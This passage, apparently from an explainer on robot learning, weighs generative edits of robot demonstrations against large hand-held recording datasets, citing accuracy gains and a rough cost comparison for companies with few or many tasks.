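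DemoFlow's results suggest that edits lose value as real data cover more of the same variation. On the real robot, the edits added 70 points with one demonstration and 31 with 50. In simulation, with 80 demonstrations per task, they added only about four, from 80.7% to 85.0%. Extra demonstrations from a single room wouldn't replace U1's edits, because they wouldn't cover the same variation.

Cost also depends on how many tasks a company has. At an assumed ten dollars an hour for labour alone, the 10,000 hours of hand-held recordings that added six points in Xiaomi's test would cost $100,000. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the same money would pay for one edited copy of eight hours of ten-frame-per-second demonstrations for each of about 48 tasks. Hand-held recordings can improve every task the policy learns later, while each set of edits mainly helps the task it was made for. A company with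 one robot bagging fruit would probably do better to pay for edits, while a company like Xiaomi, which builds a policy for many buyers and tasks, has good reason to pay for both.
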